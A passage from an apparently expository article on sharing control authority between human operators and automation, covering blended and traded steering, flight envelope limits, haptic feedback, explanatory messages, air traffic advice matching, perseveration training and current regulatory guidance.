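Blending works well when the driver and the automation steer nearly the same way, but it can be disastrous when they have different plans. Suppose there is an obstacle ahead, and the driver steers 10 degrees left while the automation steers 10 degrees right. Either would avoid the obstacle, but with λ at 0.5 the car goes straight into it.

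Switching control completely from one agent to the other avoids this problem but can lead to repeated takeovers, as it did in the Birmingham robot experiment. Chiou and colleagues trace those conflicts to their software's assumptions that the operator would be willing to hand over control and that the automation would then do better. Both assumptions were sometimes false, for instance when an operator had left the planned route to read a hazard sign. The software waited a couple of seconds after each switch before it could make another, but the conflicts continued because the disagreements lasted longer than the pause.

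Chiou and colleagues conclude that the software needs more information about what the operator is doing. A robot makes no progress when its operator leaves it standing or reverses it out of a corner, but the operator would welcome a takeover only in the first case. The software already had a rule for reversing but none for an operator who stops to inspect something, and designers cannot write a rule for every good reason to depart from a plan.

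Chiou and colleagues also suggest software that predicts the operator's goal, and an interface that lets either agent refuse a change of control. Being able to refuse would have helped the operators who were reading hazard signs, but it would not help an operator who is persisting with a failing action, because that operator would presumably refuse every time.

Designers can also leave authority where it is and adjust the limits. Airbus's limits do not account for damage or ice, which can make a wing stall at a smaller angle of attack than the software allows. In a level turn at 1.3 times the normal stall speed, an aircraft with a clean wing can bank to about 54 degrees before it stalls, but one whose wing has lost a fifth of its maximum lift can bank to only about 42 degrees (author's calculation). The fixed bank limit of 67 degrees would not prevent a stall in either case.

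Lombaerts and colleagues therefore designed protection that estimates the safe limits during flight. Airline crews tried it in a simulator on difficult approaches and landings, and the researchers report that it gave the crews significant support. The design depends on knowing the aircraft's current condition, and the researchers assumed it would also have real-time gust measurements. If this information is wrong, the automation will enforce the wrong limit.

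### Feeling a disagreement through the controls

An operator may not notice that a computer is rejecting an input. The conventional Airbus sidestick does not push back, so it gives pilots no feel for how close they are to a limit. Some cars with electronic steering have the same problem, because the computer can mix its own input with the driver's after the driver has turned the wheel. In haptic shared control, by contrast, the driver and the automation apply force to the same wheel, and each can resist the other. Lombaerts and colleagues added force feedback to the pilot's stick for a similar reason.

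In the 2026 driving experiment by George and colleagues, the automation steered toward a motorcyclist. The experiment compared haptic shared control with traded control, in which even a light push on the wheel gives the driver full authority. The table gives the differences in units of standard deviation, a measure of how much the results varied.

| Measure | Traded control compared with shared control | p-value |
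|---|---|---|
| Reaction time to the failure | 1.33 longer | Below 0.001 |
| Strongest force the driver applied | 0.57 higher | Below 0.001 |
| Shortest time remaining before a collision | 0.35 shorter | 0.03 |
| Conflict between steering forces | No detectable difference | 0.42 |

The results favor shared control, but they do not show that the force feedback itself was the reason. Drivers under shared control corrected the steering continuously, so they were already steering when the automation failed, whereas drivers under traded control could leave the steering to the automation until then. The experiment also omitted the warnings and takeover requests that a real traded-control system might have, which probably made traded control look worse.

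Drivers commented that gentle forces in the direction they wanted to go helped them understand what the car was going to do. Strong forces in the opposite direction made some feel that the car was taking control from them, and several disliked how abruptly traded control switched between driver and car. A designer who uses the wheel to signal a disagreement therefore has to make the force strong enough for the driver to notice but weak enough to overcome.

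Drivers' feelings are a poor guide to which design is safer. Those who reacted later to the failure tended to report more control over the car. Drivers also rated how well the car had understood them, although its software followed a prerecorded path and could not adapt to them. George and colleagues point out that carefully tuned steering forces can create a feeling of mutual understanding where none exists. That feeling could make a driver slower to suspect that the car is heading for a motorcyclist.

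### Showing intent and giving a reason

If the automation shows what it is about to do, the operator can object or give up control before the two conflict. Announcing the action may not be enough, since the Birmingham software announced every switch and operators still took control back. In the 2011 Toulouse trial, the message explained the robot's behavior, and almost everyone who saw it let the robot leave. It is unclear from these two experiments how much the explanation mattered, because leaving was the correct action in Toulouse, while the Birmingham software often intervened when it should not have.

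Giving operators the reason for an automated action can help whether the automation is right or wrong. An operator who reads "Battery low: returning to base" learns something that should change their mind. An operator who reads "Progress too slow: switching to automatic" while inspecting a hazard sign can tell that the software has misinterpreted the delay, and can take back control with more confidence. A good explanation should therefore make operators more likely to give way when the automation is right and less likely when it is wrong. Researchers need to test both cases, since a message that makes operators give way every time would seem to work if they tested only cases where the automation is right.

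Designers must also decide what happens if the operator doesn't answer. Under management by consent, the automation acts only after the operator agrees, while under management by exception, it acts unless the operator objects. Management by consent is risky if the operator is too absorbed to respond. In the 2025 analysis of a learning-enabled aircraft system, discussed earlier, the system could go on using a bad sensor because the pilot had not answered its question. Under management by exception, the system would have switched sensors, but a pilot who missed the message could not have stopped a mistaken switch. The study analyzed the design for possible failures, so it does not measure how often pilots would disagree with the system or fail to respond.

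### Advice that matches the operator's own strategy

Operators may reject good advice because they would have solved the problem differently. In *Strategic Conformance*, Westin (2017) tested this in air traffic control, where controllers often have several safe ways to keep two aircraft apart.

Westin recorded how sixteen experienced air traffic controllers resolved a conflict between aircraft that appeared four times in a simulation. The controllers didn't know it was the same conflict each time. In a later simulation, they met the conflict again and received advice that seemed to come from an automated system. The advice was actually a recording of either their own solution or a colleague's contrasting solution, and both were safe. The controllers accepted their own solutions more often, agreed with them more strongly and responded to them faster.

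In 25 percent of cases, however, controllers disagreed with their own solutions. To find out why, Westin examined how consistently they solved the repeated conflicts. They were consistent about the general approach, such as sending one aircraft in front of or behind the other, but not about details, such as which way to turn an aircraft and by how many degrees. A system that copies one exact solution may therefore suggest something different from what the same controller wants the next time.

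Westin also tested whether controllers were prejudiced against machines. Five experienced controllers received advice that supposedly came from either a person or an automated system. In questionnaires they slightly preferred the human adviser, but their behavior in the simulation showed no preference. With only five people, the experiment could easily have missed a preference in their behavior.

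These results concern acceptance of the advice rather than accuracy. Both kinds of advice were safe, so a controller lost nothing by rejecting either. Westin warns that matched advice can increase trust in a system however well or badly it performs. Matched advice could also make perseveration worse. Software that had learned from the Toulouse robot operators might have advised them to stay and finish reading the target, the strategy they needed to abandon.

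Another of Westin's experiments suggests a better use of the display. Nine trainee controllers used two versions of a diagram that showed the options for an aircraft in conflict with another. One version showed only a band of headings, while the other showed more about how the two aircraft's movements were related. The trainees understood the more detailed version better, and with it they more often solved conflicts by changing an aircraft's speed, or both its speed and heading.

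The study was small, and the trainees were not persisting with a failing action. But it shows that a display can affect which solutions people choose without recommending any of them. That could help an operator who keeps repeating one action, often because no other comes to mind. A robot's screen could show, for example, how far it can travel on the remaining battery and when it could return to the target after charging.

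### Practice in letting go

Knowing how a system works does not guarantee that a person will recognize a conflict or give up a failing action. The pilots in Pizziol and colleagues' experiment and the robot operators in Toulouse had practiced the problems they later faced, and many still missed or mishandled them. Neither experiment included an untrained group, so the training may have reduced these errors without preventing them.

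One likely reason is that people knew what they were practicing. Pilots in Kinney and O'Hare's simulator experiment coped much better with an expected engine failure than with an unexpected one. If operators rehearse a low battery right after an instructor explains it, they learn the correct response but get little practice in noticing the problem during another task or in leaving that task unfinished.

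Training to prevent perseveration should include unannounced problems that arise when the operator is close to finishing a task, and it should reward stopping. Operators could also agree on a stopping point beforehand, such as a fuel level at which a crew will land whatever else is happening. If the crew of United 173 had decided to head for the runway at 5,000 pounds of fuel, they would not have needed to judge how much longer they could work on the landing gear.

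Researchers could test whether this kind of practice works by teaching two groups the same facts about a robot. One group would then rehearse giving up control partway through a task, while the other spent the same time practicing steering. Later, both would face a different kind of conflict without warning. The test should also include a conflict in which the automation is wrong, because a group that had learned to always give up control would do badly there despite doing well when the automation was right.

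Before the 737 MAX returned to service, the FAA required pilots to train for a runaway stabilizer in a simulator. The redesigned software limits MCAS, so pilots should rarely if ever need that skill against MCAS itself. It is sensible to rely on the software limit first and training second, because the limit applies on every flight, while pilots may not respond as trained when they are surprised, stressed or months out of practice.

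### What current guidance requires

Official guidance sets some conditions on automation but leaves much of the choice about authority to designers. The US rule on airliner autopilots requires that crews be able to overpower the autopilot without creating a potential hazard, a requirement the A300 at Nagoya would not have met. SKYbrary's *SE040* records an industry safety recommendation on envelope protection, that new aircraft should protect against low speed, excessive bank and uneven thrust "using hard or soft limits", which allows both the Airbus and the Boeing approach.

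There is less guidance on adaptive systems. O'Hara and Higgins found that existing standards include adaptive automation as an option but offer relatively few guidelines for dividing the work or designing the details. Their review is not regulatory guidance, although the Nuclear Regulatory Commission may use it when deciding whether to act. They also found that adaptive systems work better when they follow the etiquette of a human crew, which includes choosing a suitable moment to interrupt.

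For cars, the engineering standard SAE J3016 assigns responsibility more clearly than control. At Level 2, where the car handles steering and speed, the driver must supervise continuously and remains responsible for the driving. George and colleagues argue that such systems also need a clear allocation of authority and should be easy to override. Otherwise, a driver could be responsible for a collision after trying and failing to override the car's steering.
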